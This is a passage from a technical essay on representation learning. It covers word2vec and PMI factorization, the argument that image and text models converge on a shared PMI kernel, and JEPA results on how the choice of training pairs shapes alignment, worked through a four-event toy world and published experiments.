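Suppose that a pair's probability is P as a positive and Q under independence, with one negative per positive. Its approximate loss, leaving out constants, is

P(−x/2 + x²/8) + Q(x/2 + x²/8)

The minimum is at x = 2(P − Q)/(P + Q). In terms of the ratio to chance, r = P/Q, this gives the table

M* = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

M* and PMI are both zero when r = 1, and they are close when r is near 1:

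| Pair | Ratio to chance | M* | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 2.08 | 0.701 | 0.732 |
| An event with its partner | 1.28 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| An event with either other event | 0.32 | −1.030 | −1.139 |
| A pair that never occurs together | 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| "Doctors" and "nurses" | about 1,700 | 1.998 | 7.4 |

Karkada and colleagues show that PMI = M* + (M*)³/12 + (M*)⁵/80 + …, and they describe M* as a very close approximation to PMI. That is true in the four-event world, but M* compresses strong associations because it can't go above 2 or below −2. A pair that occurs together 20 times as often as expected by chance has a PMI of 3.0, and "doctors" and "nurses" have a PMI of 7.4, but the first pair's M* of 1.81 is only slightly lower than the second's. The M* and PMI tables rank pairs in the same order, but their values can differ greatly.

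The limits make M* much easier to approximate. Very negative entries dominate a least-squares fit to PMI, even though they belong to rare pairs and carry little information. In M*, the entry for an unseen pair is only −2.

Karkada and colleagues also give each word the same vector in both roles and reweight the pairs so that errors in all cells count equally. Apart from a constant, the loss is then proportional to the squared difference between WWᵀ and M*. With d dimensions, the best embedding keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, provided those eigenvalues are not negative. Each coordinate of a word's vector is its value in one pattern multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue.

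In the four-event world, the strongest pattern in M* contrasts the beach events with the ski events and has an eigenvalue of 3.01. A one-dimensional embedding would put A and B at 0.87 and C and D at −0.87. The patterns that contrast A with B and C with D each have an eigenvalue of 0.46. Karkada and colleagues also find that a model starting from very small vectors learns the patterns one after another, each in a time roughly proportional to 1/eigenvalue. It would therefore separate the beach from the ski slope about six times faster than the wave from the gull.

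They compared several methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies was as follows:

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| The simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Direct factorization of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct factorization of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% |

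The principal directions of the word2vec embeddings were also closer to those of the simplified model than to those from positive PMI. PMI probably did poorly because of its extreme negative values, not the logarithm, since Korchinski and colleagues solved more analogies with log ratios than with raw ratios once they had added their 0.01. PMI is still the optimum of the original loss with unlimited dimensions, but M* is a better guide to what a word2vec model of ordinary size learns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses M* to predict geometric patterns such as the arrangement of months in a circle.

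The theorem covers only the simplified model. When Karkada and colleagues tested the changes separately, the quadratic loss hardly affected how word2vec learned, while the reweighting caused the clean separation between patterns. Without suitable weights, the best embedding has no known formula.

### Word vectors and context vectors

Most users of word2vec discard the context vectors and compare words by their word vectors. But Levy and Goldberg's result concerns only inner products between word vectors and context vectors, so it doesn't imply that the inner product of two word vectors equals the PMI of the two words.

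In fact the objective leaves the similarities among word vectors open. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W with WA and C with C(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The product is the same as before:

(WA)(A⁻¹Cᵀ) = WCᵀ

The loss therefore doesn't change either. But the inner products among word vectors go from WWᵀ to WAAᵀWᵀ, and these two matrices are equal for every W only if A is a rotation or reflection. Fan credits Mu, Yang and Zheng with pointing out in 2018 that the objective has infinitely many equivalent solutions.

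SVD gives some simple examples. It writes the table as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the patterns, and we can assign those strengths to the word vectors, to the context vectors, or half to each by taking square roots. In the four-event world with k = 1 and four dimensions, all three choices reproduce the PMI table exactly as WCᵀ. They give very different similarities among the word vectors:

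| Strengths assigned to | A with A | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context vectors only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally | 1.382 | 0.897 | −0.490 |
| Word vectors only | 3.194 | 2.958 | −2.232 |
| *PMI, for comparison* | 0.732 | 0.247 | −1.139 |

Putting all the strengths in the word vectors makes the wave and the gull nearly identical, while putting them all in the context vectors makes the wave no more similar to the gull than to the snow. Even the equal split doesn't reproduce PMI, because this PMI table has a negative eigenvalue.

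The choice matters in practice too. Levy and Goldberg found that equal splitting worked much better on semantic tasks than giving all the strengths to the word vectors, though they had no theoretical explanation for this. They also cite earlier work in which assigning none of the strengths to the word vectors did well on many tasks. (Practical embeddings keep only the strongest patterns, so this doesn't make all words unrelated, as it does in the table.)

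Training may determine how the factorization is split between the two tables, which the objective leaves open. If the steps are very small and use all the data at once, the difference WᵀW − CᵀC stays constant, because the loss depends on the tables only through their product. When both tables start near zero, the difference stays near zero, which leads to the equal split, up to a rotation. Real word2vec takes larger steps on random samples, so we should expect only approximate balance. Karkada and colleagues tie the tables from the start, so their theorem doesn't show that ordinary word2vec balances them.

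Tying the word and context tables removes this ambiguity because the loss then directly adjusts the similarity between two words. The learners in Huh and colleagues' paper do the equivalent by using one encoder for both members of a pair. Image–text models such as CLIP use separate encoders, so their loss fixes the similarity between an image and a caption but doesn't directly fix the similarity between two images. Scaling every embedding to length 1 still rules out most of the alternatives.

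## The argument that all modalities reach one PMI kernel

The optimum derived for contrastive losses concerns one learner and one kind of data. Huh and colleagues extend it to every kind of data, with an argument that depends more on their assumptions about observation than on contrastive learning.

### From events to a shared kernel

In the idealized world, the history of events z₁ to z_T comes from an unknown distribution P(Z). Huh and colleagues regard knowledge of P(Z) as a world model, because it would support many kinds of predictions. The learners receive only observations of the events. The mapping from events to observations is bijective in each modality, so each event has its own picture and its own text.

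An image learner with a single encoder, f_X, draws its positive pairs from nearby moments. As we saw, its best score is then PMI plus a constant:

⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ = PMI(x_a, x_b) + c_X

This is still a statement about pictures. To get from pictures to events, Huh and colleagues use the fact that picture x_a appears exactly when event z_a occurs. Two pictures therefore fall within the same window exactly as often as their two events do. In the four-event world, the wave and the gull co-occur with probability 0.08, so their photographs do too, and so do the words "wave" and "gull". Each photograph and each word also has the same overall probability as its event, 1/4. The PMI is 0.247 in all three cases. If f_Y is the text encoder, it follows that

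⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

The two learners can reach the same kernel without captioned photographs. They don't have to observe the same stretch of history, as long as both histories follow P(Z) and are long enough. Only a researcher who wants to compare the two kernels needs to know which picture goes with which text.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, restate the argument and conclude that the learners' kernels differ only by a rotation. More precisely, the kernels can differ by a constant offset, and a rotation or reflection plus a shift always turns one set of vectors into the other.

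Huh and colleagues suggest that some representation learning algorithms may come down to a simple rule: "find an embedding in which similarity equals PMI". They illustrate this with colors on their project page. The similarity between the words "red" and "orange" should equal the similarity between a red patch and an orange patch, because both equal the PMI of the underlying events plus a constant.

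### What each step assumes

Some of the premises are explicit in the paper, and others are built into the notation.

| Premise | Stated or tacit | Step that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Events are discrete | Stated | Writing co-occurrence as a table of probabilities |
| Positives come from a time window, negatives from independent draws | Stated | Making PMI the best score |
| Inner products can express PMI plus a constant | Stated, as a "mild" smoothness condition | Going from the best score to an actual embedding |
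| Data are unlimited | Stated | Replacing observed frequencies with true probabilities |
| Training reaches the optimum | Stated | Going from the best embedding to the one a network learns |
| Observation is bijective | Stated | Equating the PMI of observations with the PMI of events |
| All modalities record one event distribution | Tacit | Equating the PMI of pictures with the PMI of texts |
| All learners use one window | Tacit | The same |

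The assumption of discreteness probably matters less than the others, because PMI doesn't depend on the units used to measure a continuous variable. If we measure temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the probability density per degree falls by a factor of 1.8. The joint density of two temperatures falls by a factor of 1.8 squared, but so does the product of their separate densities, so the PMI is unchanged. The definition of co-occurrence would need a small change, though, because it counts each moment as its own neighbor, which in a continuous world would give every event an infinite PMI with itself. Huh and colleagues mention continuous worlds only as a possible extension.

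The condition on inner products is restrictive. Huh and colleagues prove that it is sufficient but call it "somewhat strict", and they think convergence doesn't require exact representation.

The two tacit premises are easy to miss because the paper has a single P(Z) and a single symbol for the window. Suppose that the four-event table describes consecutive moments, and that each event depends only on the one before it. An image learner that pairs consecutive moments will learn the familiar PMI values. A text learner that pairs moments two steps apart will not:

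| Pair | PMI one step apart | PMI two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 0.732 | 0.433 |
| An event with its partner | 0.247 | 0.324 |
| An event with either other event | −1.139 | −0.621 |

Both learners observe the same events without loss, and both reach their optimum, yet their kernels differ by more than a constant. A difference in the event distribution would have a similar effect. If people write about skiers on the beach more often than they photograph them, the text learner will give skiers and beaches a higher PMI, even if every observation is bijective.

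Huh and colleagues support the premise that training reaches the optimum with three plausible pressures, but they do not prove it. A larger network can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that do well on all of them. They also expect large networks to favor simple representations among those that fit the data.

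"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares 78 vision models, grouped by how many of 19 benchmark tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. We would expect this if better models were approaching a common optimum, but the evidence is indirect. Some of the models were trained on synthetic images, which could explain part of the variety among the weaker ones. Many of the others were trained without a contrastive loss, so their agreement doesn't show that the common optimum is the PMI kernel.

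### Relabeling and the choice of loss

In this argument, bijection, together with the shared distribution and window, gives all the modalities the same kernel. The contrastive loss determines only which kernel they share, in this case the PMI kernel.

If we number each event and replace its photograph and caption with that number, the image data and the text data become identical. A loss that depends only on the embeddings and on how often pairs occur is therefore the same function for both.

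Balestriero and LeCun prove this in a lemma called "Renderings Only Change Coordinates". If f is an image encoder and h(z) is the vector that f gives to the picture of event z, then the loss of f on pictures equals the loss of h on events. Every function h of the events also corresponds to exactly one image encoder, because each picture belongs to one event. Finding the best image encoder is therefore the same problem as finding the best function of the events, and the same is true for text encoders. If all the best functions have the same kernel, every modality reaches that kernel. The proof does not use logarithms or negative pairs.

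Their theorem is about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give the two members of a positive pair similar embeddings, while a second term in the loss prevents them from giving everything the same embedding. In one version, the coordinates must be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best embedding is then a spectral embedding, made of the leading non-constant patterns of the random walk between events. With one dimension, it puts the beach events at 1 and the ski events at −1.

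We can compare this kernel with those of two contrastive losses from earlier, all for the same four-event world:

| Loss | Event with itself | With its partner | With either other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE at τ = 1, ignoring the offset | 0.732 | 0.247 | −1.139 |
| Spectral contrastive loss | 2.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| JEPA with one dimension | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An image learner and a text learner in the same row would have the same kernel, but two image learners from different rows would have different kernels even though they had seen the same photographs.

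The best kernel must also be unique, which bijection doesn't guarantee. If the JEPA has a second dimension, it can use either the pattern that contrasts A with B or the one that contrasts C with D, because both have an eigenvalue of 0.2. The image learner might use its second coordinate to separate the wave from the gull, while the text learner uses it to separate the snow from the skier. Both reach the lowest possible loss, but the inner product of the wave and the gull is −1 in the image model and 1 in the text model. Balestriero and LeCun rule this out by requiring a gap between the last eigenvalue that the embedding uses and the next one. PMI avoids this problem when the embedding has enough dimensions and positive pairs link all the events, because it is then the unique optimum up to a constant.

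Doubting that real models learn PMI is therefore not, by itself, a reason to doubt that they converge. But the relabeling argument also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If images and texts are the same data under different names, it follows almost immediately that ideal learners agree. The interesting empirical question is how closely real images and texts fit that description.

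Huh and colleagues allow that events may be only labels for observations. In that case, the relabeling is literal, and the joint distribution of the labels is itself the Platonic reality.

### Networks that respond to format

What a real network learns depends on the form of its inputs as well as on how often they occur together. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way. We can undo this, so it is a bijection, and it leaves every co-occurrence probability unchanged. An ideal learner would therefore be unaffected. Yet *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes such a rearrangement as "highly destructive" to a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. *Position* (2025) reports that, in a test on handwritten digits, the rearrangement raised a convolutional network's error rate from 2.2% to 6.0%. Convolutional networks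 look for patterns among neighboring pixels, which the rearrangement separates.

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on text. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on 12 languages and on versions with the words of each sentence in a different order. The reordering followed a fixed, reversible rule, so an ideal model would assign each reordered sentence the same total probability as the original. But in 11 of the 12 languages, GPT-2 predicted the original text better than every reordered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring words in pairs made no significant difference.

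Larger models may be less sensitive to relabeling. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing among at each step. A shuffle fixed for each sentence length raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2 but only 17% for Qwen2.5-14B, which is about 100 times larger. Complete reversal barely changed perplexity, even for GPT-2, so the kind of relabeling matters too.

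The Qwen models differ from GPT-2 in their earlier training as well as their size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Within the Qwen family, the increase stayed at about 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. This is modest support for the idea that scale makes format irrelevant.

These experiments used classifiers and next-word predictors, and they measured performance rather than kernels. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, studied contrastive learners directly. Each positive pair was two altered copies of one photograph, with a few random-looking pixels added that identified the original. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer achieved a much lower contrastive loss than a convolutional network, but their representations were almost useless for telling what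 the photographs showed. The convolutional network ignored the added pixels and did well at this task, even though its loss was far from the optimum.

Saunshi and colleagues explain this with a lemma. If altered copies of different photographs never coincide, we can shuffle the embeddings among the photographs without raising the loss. A solution that groups dogs with dogs then has no lower loss than one that scatters them among the trucks. Ordinary alterations seem to nearly meet this condition. Given an altered copy, a network could tell which of 5,000 photographs of the same class it came from with more than 99.5% accuracy. So when two dog photographs get similar embeddings, it is probably because the network is biased toward certain kinds of solution rather than because the photographs co-occur.

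HaoChen and Ma (2022) reach a compatible result in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They find that networks of limited capacity recover the groupings in the data that suit their architecture and ignore many others.

Better training alone would not remove this dependence on format. In the idealized world, every event recurs often enough for a learner to count its co-occurrences. Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so a network has to infer how a new one relates to the rest from what it looks like. A learner that treated photographs as arbitrary labels could infer nothing about one it had not seen. Balestriero and LeCun accept that training on finite data relies on the network's built-in preferences, which their theorem leaves out. Two real networks might still agree closely, but the relabeling argument can't explain their agreement on new inputs unless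 those preferences lead to the same kernel for pixels as for words.

### The limits that Huh and colleagues set

Huh and colleagues say that the kernel represents "certain pairwise statistics" of P(Z), which is much less than P(Z) itself. For example, two worlds might each have only two possible events, heads and tails. In the first, every event is a fair coin flip. In the second, the next event is heads 90% of the time if the previous two events match, and tails 90% of the time if they differ.

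Any two events up to two steps apart are independent in both worlds, so a two-step window gives both the same PMI kernel. But an observer who knew the second world's rule could predict its next event correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% in the first world. Co-occurrence also ignores order, so a world that repeats A, B, C forever has the same PMI kernel as one that repeats C, B, A.

Ramidi and Scharp point out that P(Z) is the distribution that produces events, so it can't be the representation that networks converge to. They take the shared PMI kernel to be what Huh and colleagues mean by knowledge of P(Z). If so, that knowledge is partial, because the kernel captures which events tend to occur near each other, but many predictions also depend on sequences and combinations.

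Huh and colleagues also say that their proof strictly holds only for bijective observations. As examples of what one modality may fail to convey, they give the experience of a total solar eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. Random observations also break the proof, because one event can then produce several pictures.

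They suggest a weaker version for such cases, in which the information shared by two kinds of data and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models' representations can align. As preliminary support, they report that longer captions align better with images. They leave open whether the limit matters in practice, and Koepke and colleagues conclude from their own measurements that it does. Ramidi and Scharp object more fundamentally that much writing and many images don't record events at all.

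Finally, Huh and colleagues expect that other modeling assumptions could lead to other endpoints. The comparison of losses above supports this, since replacing InfoNCE with a JEPA changes the endpoint even though the idealized world stays the same. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is still no agreement on which object real representations approach. PMI itself does seem to work in one case from Huh and colleagues, a study of colors in which co-occurrence in images and in text gives roughly the same arrangement.

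## The argument that the choice of training pairs fixes the endpoint

In the idealized world of Huh and colleagues, positive pairs are events that fall within the same window, but in practice the people who train a network choose its pairs. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of pairs matters more than scale for whether separately trained encoders reach the same representation.

### Agreement up to one rotation

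The joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) of the previous section get their name from predicting the embedding of one member of a positive pair from the embedding of the other, rather than reconstructing pixels or words. In the version that Balestriero and LeCun analyze, one member's embedding serves directly as the prediction of the other's, so the loss measures how far apart the two embeddings are. A second term keeps the encoder from giving every input the same embedding, so the method needs no negative pairs.

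Their Theorem 1 has three premises. Each modality observes the same finite world without loss, all modalities draw positive pairs from the same co-occurrence distribution, and the best encoder is unique up to rotation. There is then a single embedding h of the events such that

f_X(x_z) = Q_X h(z) and f_Y(y_z) = Q_Y h(z)

where x_z and y_z are the picture and the text of event z, and Q_X and Q_Y are rotations or reflections. A single rotation therefore carries every picture's embedding onto the embedding of its text. The proof is the relabeling argument from the previous section, which makes the two encoders' training problems identical.

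Whether that problem has only one solution is the difficult part. Proposition 1 settles this for JEPAs with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, a constraint known as whitening. With k coordinates, the lowest possible loss is

2(1 − μ₁) + 2(1 − μ₂) + … + 2(1 − μ_k)

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the non-constant patterns in the random walk between events, from largest to smallest. Only the spectral embedding, which uses the k leading patterns, reaches this loss. It is unique up to rotation if μ_k is strictly larger than μ_(k+1), and the difference between them is the spectral gap.

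Suppose a one-coordinate encoder puts the beach events at 1 and the ski events at −1. Only the 16% of positive pairs that join the two places add to its loss. Each of these pairs has a squared distance of 4, so the loss is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64, which equals 2(1 − 0.68). If the encoder instead used its coordinate to separate the wave from the gull, its loss would be 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6.

### The same table as PMI, but a different function of it

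This endpoint depends on the same co-occurrence table as the PMI kernel. Each entry of the PMI table reflects how often that pair occurs together, whereas a whitened JEPA uses the eigenvalues only to select which patterns to keep, then gives them all the same size.

This can make agreement easier. In the previous section, an image learner that paired consecutive moments and a text learner that paired moments two steps apart ended with different PMI kernels. Taking two steps of the random walk squares its eigenvalues, so 0.68 becomes 0.46 and 0.2 becomes 0.04, but the patterns and their order stay the same. Two JEPAs with one coordinate would therefore agree exactly. More generally, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the disagreement is small when the difference between the two tables is small relative to the spectral gap.

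With three coordinates, a JEPA keeps every non-constant pattern of the four-event world. Its kernel is then 3 for an event with itself and −1 for any two different events, so the wave is no closer to the gull than to the snow. Any other co-occurrence table for four equally likely events would give the same kernel, so the kernel carries no information about which events occur together. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Platonic Reasoning* that, in general, with k coordinates and only k + 1 possible inputs, all whitened encoders are the same up to rotation, whatever their training pairs. Agreement between encoders is informative only when they have to leave out some patterns, as they do with ordinary text.

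### Good and bad views

The members of a positive pair are also called views. Balestriero and LeCun call them good views if they are separate observations of related events, such as two photographs or two captions of one scene. Bad views are two corruptions of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph or two copies of one sentence with different words masked.

The difference lies in what the two views share besides the event. Details such as a photograph's camera angle and lighting, or a caption's wording, are called nuisance. Two photographs of a wave may differ in lighting, but two crops of one photograph usually have the same lighting.

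Suppose photographs in the four-event world are either bright or dim, with equal probability and regardless of the event. If the two members of a positive pair have independent lighting, the pattern that contrasts bright with dim has an eigenvalue of 0, and a JEPA doesn't encode it. If the two members instead have the same lighting 95% of the time, because they are crops of one photograph, that eigenvalue rises to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the pattern that contrasts the beach with the ski slope. A JEPA with one coordinate would then put bright pictures at 1 and dim ones at −1, whatever event they showed. No rotation could make this representation match a text encoder's, because the captions don't mention the lighting.

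Proposition 3 generalizes this example. When corruptions act on the event and the nuisance independently, a JEPA with k coordinates uses at least one of them to encode nuisance if and only if the corruptions preserve some nuisance pattern better than they preserve the k-th strongest event pattern.

"Good" here means good for alignment. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructed a small task in which a token depended on both the scene and the nuisance. A whitened JEPA represented the scene more faithfully than a network trained to predict the token, but a linear classifier on the JEPA's representation predicted the token 0.287 nats worse.

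### Text encoders trained on different pairs

Balestriero and LeCun tested the effect of training pairs on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. They trained an image encoder on crops and, separately, several text encoders of the same size on the captions. To measure retrieval, they fitted one rotation on held-out pairs and checked whether an image's own caption was among the five nearest of 1,000.

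| Training of the text encoder | Mutual nearest-neighbor score (k = 10) | Own caption in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 13.3% |
| JEPA, masked spans of one caption | 0.047 | 9.5% |
| Next-word prediction, one caption | 0.042 | 7.7% |
| Next-word prediction, two captions of one photograph | 0.043 | 8.3% |
| Chance | 0.010 | 0.5% |

The last kind of training serves as a control. It also gave the network captions that belong together, but they barely helped, so the benefit depends on using them as positive pairs. Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for the good-view JEPA, which may exaggerate its lead. When they replaced their small image encoder with DINOv2, a much stronger vision model, the scores for the first three kinds of training rose to 0.232, 0.132 and 0.122.

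Even after the best rotation, the image and text embeddings from these encoders are still far from a perfect match. Their correlation was 0.70 along the leading direction of the text space but only about 0.1 by the 60th of its 384 directions. The theory predicts the best agreement for well-separated leading patterns, but noise in the weaker directions would produce a similar decline.

A captioning experiment gives some support for a rotation in particular. Balestriero and LeCun connected frozen image encoders to a caption writer trained only on text. When they fitted a rotation on Flickr photographs and tested it on a different collection, COCO, the captions scored 0.802 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. An unrestricted linear map scored 0.635 and a small neural network 0.585, although the linear map had done slightly better than the rotation on Flickr. We would expect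 this if the two spaces differ by a rotation, but a rotation also has fewer free parameters, which makes it less likely to overfit.

The larger experiments used text associated with 940 million web images. Each image had its alt-text (the description in the web page's code) and two captions written by an image-captioning model. A 109-million-parameter text encoder trained with these texts as good views scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia benchmark, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model. The same encoder trained on the same texts scored 0.111 with next-word prediction and 0.088 with bad views.

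The 0.184 is an average of three runs. Another run, with an earlier choice of regularization weight, scored only 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the final weight after seeing that result. The average of all four runs, 0.168, is still above Qwen's score.

They also report that next-word prediction needs 42 times as many training samples as good views. A good-view encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and next-word prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. However, each good-view sample contained three texts, so the difference in the number of texts was only 14-fold. They didn't score the next-word model at any earlier point, so it may have reached 0.11 sooner. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of samples is more reliable, and after 21.6 million samples, a smaller encoder scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-word prediction.

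The composition of the texts matters as much as the views. Scores on the Wikipedia benchmark for encoders trained on the texts of 50 million images show this:

| Texts for each image | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two machine captions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine captions only | 0.096 | 0.092 |

Good views doubled the score when they paired alt-text with a literal description, but hardly changed it when both texts were machine captions, though they still raised Flickr retrieval from 32.5% to 38.6%. The captioning model also processed the images with a vision encoder trained on image–text pairs, so information from paired data could enter a text encoder through the choice of positives. When Balestriero and LeCun paired alt-text with a paraphrase by a text-only model, on a smaller set, good views scored 0.060 and bad views 0.055.

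In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun removed the captioning model. For each of 10 million Wikipedia sentences, a text-only language model wrote two descriptions of one imagined photograph related to the sentence. A 109-million-parameter encoder trained on these descriptions scored 0.188 against the largest DINOv2 model, while the best of 30 language models, with up to 284 billion parameters, scored 0.169. So the advantage over language models does not depend on captions from a model with access to the images.

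But Balestriero and LeCun selected their text pairs for agreement with a vision model. They tried several prompts for generating views and kept the one whose encoder aligned best with DINOv2 on a few hundred captioned photographs. They also prove that for any frozen encoder, good or bad, some distribution of text pairs yields a JEPA that aligns with it as well as any text encoder can. If the right pairs can align a text encoder with any such target, its agreement with DINOv2 is weak evidence that training on text would produce that agreement without pairs selected for it.

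### Pairs that always show the same event

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, takes the phrase "two observations of one scene" literally, which creates a problem for the proof. If every observation determines its event, two observations of one scene always show the same event. The random walk then never leaves its starting point, so its transition matrix is the identity. Every eigenvalue is 1, so there is no spectral gap.

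The loss also stops distinguishing between encoders, because any function of the event gives both members of a pair the same embedding, so every whitened function has a loss of zero. In the four-event world, an image encoder with one coordinate might put the beach events at 1 and the ski events at −1, while a text encoder might put the wave and the snow at 1 and the gull and the skier at −1. Both are optimal, but they are uncorrelated, and reversing the sign of either one doesn't make them match. Li proves that two optimal encoders with k coordinates can be completely orthogonal whenever there are at least 2k + 1 events. With 60 events and 8 coordinates, the set of optimal encoders has 436 dimensions, while the set of rotations of any one encoder has only 28.

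Balestriero and LeCun can reply that their formal definition is broader than the phrase. It allows the two views to show different events, drawn from any symmetric co-occurrence distribution, though two captions of one photograph are still a same-scene pair. The four-event table qualifies, since 48% of its pairs join different events, and it has a gap after the first pattern, so the theorem isn't vacuous. Li accepts this reading but points out that the theorem then depends on a premise about uniqueness that the experiments do not establish.

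Real captions probably avoid the worst case because they are ambiguous. Suppose people sometimes describe both the wave and the gull as "a day at the beach". That caption forms positive pairs with "a wave" and with "a gull", which links the two indirectly. Li shows that the best text encoder can be unique up to rotation if these overlaps produce a spectral gap. But Theorem 1 requires a caption to identify one event, which this caption does not do. Photographs overlap in other ways, so an image encoder may have a different optimum.

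In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun note that exact same-event views have no gap and leave the JEPA free to choose among functions of the event. Imagined views are different because the language model invents a new scene that only resembles the original. On Flickr30k, with DINOv2 as the image encoder, using imagined views put the correct caption first for 30.9% of images, compared with 24.6% using the other human captions of the same photograph. This fits Li's diagnosis, but Balestriero and LeCun have another explanation. A second human caption often mentions something that the first leaves out, such as graffiti on a wall, and an encoder cannot predict this from the first caption.

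Xu raises a separate problem. The experiments used LeJEPA instead of the whitening constraint of Proposition 1. LeJEPA's regularizer pushes the embeddings toward a normal distribution, and Balestriero and LeCun only assumed uniqueness under it. Xu constructed a world with two scenes and two observations of each. A one-coordinate encoder that ignores nuisance can produce only two values, which match a normal distribution poorly. Mapping the four observations to −1.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 matches it better and brings the total loss below 0.37, while every encoder that ignores nuisance has a loss above 0.41. So every optimal encoder in this world retains nuisance even though the views are good, and the optimum isn't unique up to rotation.

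Xu chose these worlds to produce a failure. In a second world, with 512 coordinates, the proof guarantees only that more than 0.015% of the embedding's variance is nuisance. The examples show that Theorem 1 does not automatically extend to LeJEPA, but they don't show that real encoders retain much nuisance.

The experiments are still good evidence that pairs affect alignment. Li agrees that the ordering of good views, bad views and next-word prediction holds, but sets aside the 42-fold figure, partly because one of the runs repeated its data. Balestriero and LeCun varied the proportion of good pairs and kept the rest of the training the same. Flickr retrieval rose from 26% with no good pairs to 28% when a tenth of the pairs were good, and to 31–33% when three tenths were. This gradual effect is hard to attribute to anything but the pairs, but it does not show that the encoders are approaching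 a unique optimum.

### What happens to PMI

The same-event problem also applies to the PMI kernel. If positive pairs always show the same event, then P(z, z) = P(z), and the PMI of an event with itself is

log [ P(z) / (P(z) P(z)) ] = −log P(z)

For two different events, the PMI is log 0, or minus infinity. In the four-event world, the diagonal entries become 1.386 and all the others become minus infinity. The table shows how rare each event is but not which events go together. InfoNCE does not fix even the diagonal, because Johnson and colleagues showed that each group of items that never pairs with the others has its own free offset, and here every event is a separate group.

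No finite embeddings can reach this target, so a contrastive learner can only push different events apart. With enough dimensions, it can push them all equally far apart, and an image learner and a text learner would then agree only that the events are distinct. With fewer dimensions, some events have to be closer than others, and the pairs don't determine which. Saunshi and colleagues found that the pairs also leave this choice open when altered copies of different photographs never coincide.

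SimCLR, whose positives are two altered crops of one photograph, can come close to this case. Suppose we treat each of a million photographs as an event, and no crop could come from two of them. Two crops of one photograph would then have a PMI of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, and all other pairs would have a PMI of minus infinity. Only overlaps between their crops can connect two photographs, as when tight crops of two beaches both show only sand.

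The amount of overlap depends on the alterations. Johnson and colleagues studied this by keeping 10, 20 or 50 random pixels from images of handwritten digits. When they kept more pixels, the random walk moved more slowly between digits and the eigenvalues were closer to 1, as they are in the same-event case. Stronger alterations create more links, but some will join unrelated scenes. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that good views determine the table by design, while the table for bad views depends on how densely the data cover each scene.

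We can also treat the contents of each crop as an event. One crop of a beach photograph may show the wave and another the gull, so SimCLR's pairs do join different events. This is co-occurrence within a window of space, which the argument of Huh and colleagues allows. The resulting PMI would be informative, but it would also include whatever else the crops share. Suppose that crops follow the four-event table and agree on lighting 95% of the time, as before. The PMI of a bright wave with other pictures is then:

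| Picture | Lighting independent | Lighting shared 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bright wave | 0.732 | 1.374 |
| Dim wave | 0.732 | −1.570 |
| Bright gull | 0.247 | 0.889 |
| Dim gull | 0.247 | −2.056 |
| Bright snow | −1.139 | −0.498 |
| Dim snow | −1.139 | −3.442 |

If training pairs are chosen because they share lighting, the resulting kernel makes a bright wave more similar to bright snow than to a dim wave. A contrastive learner that reached this kernel would be at its optimum, but a text learner whose captions never mention lighting could not match it.

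SimCLR reduces the problem by randomly changing the colors of each crop. If the crops agreed on lighting only 60% of the time, the bright wave would have a PMI of 0.509 with a dim wave and −0.957 with bright snow. The PMI kernel that SimCLR approaches therefore depends both on which events occur together and on how strongly its designers alter the crops.

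## The argument that the endpoint describes usage and data, not reality

The PMI table is shaped both by the designers who choose training pairs and by the people who decided which scenes to photograph and what to write about them. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging and that kernels are a suitable way to compare them, but rejects the conclusion that models are converging on an ideal reality. On its reading, they converge on a record of how people use words and images.

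### What the mathematics compares

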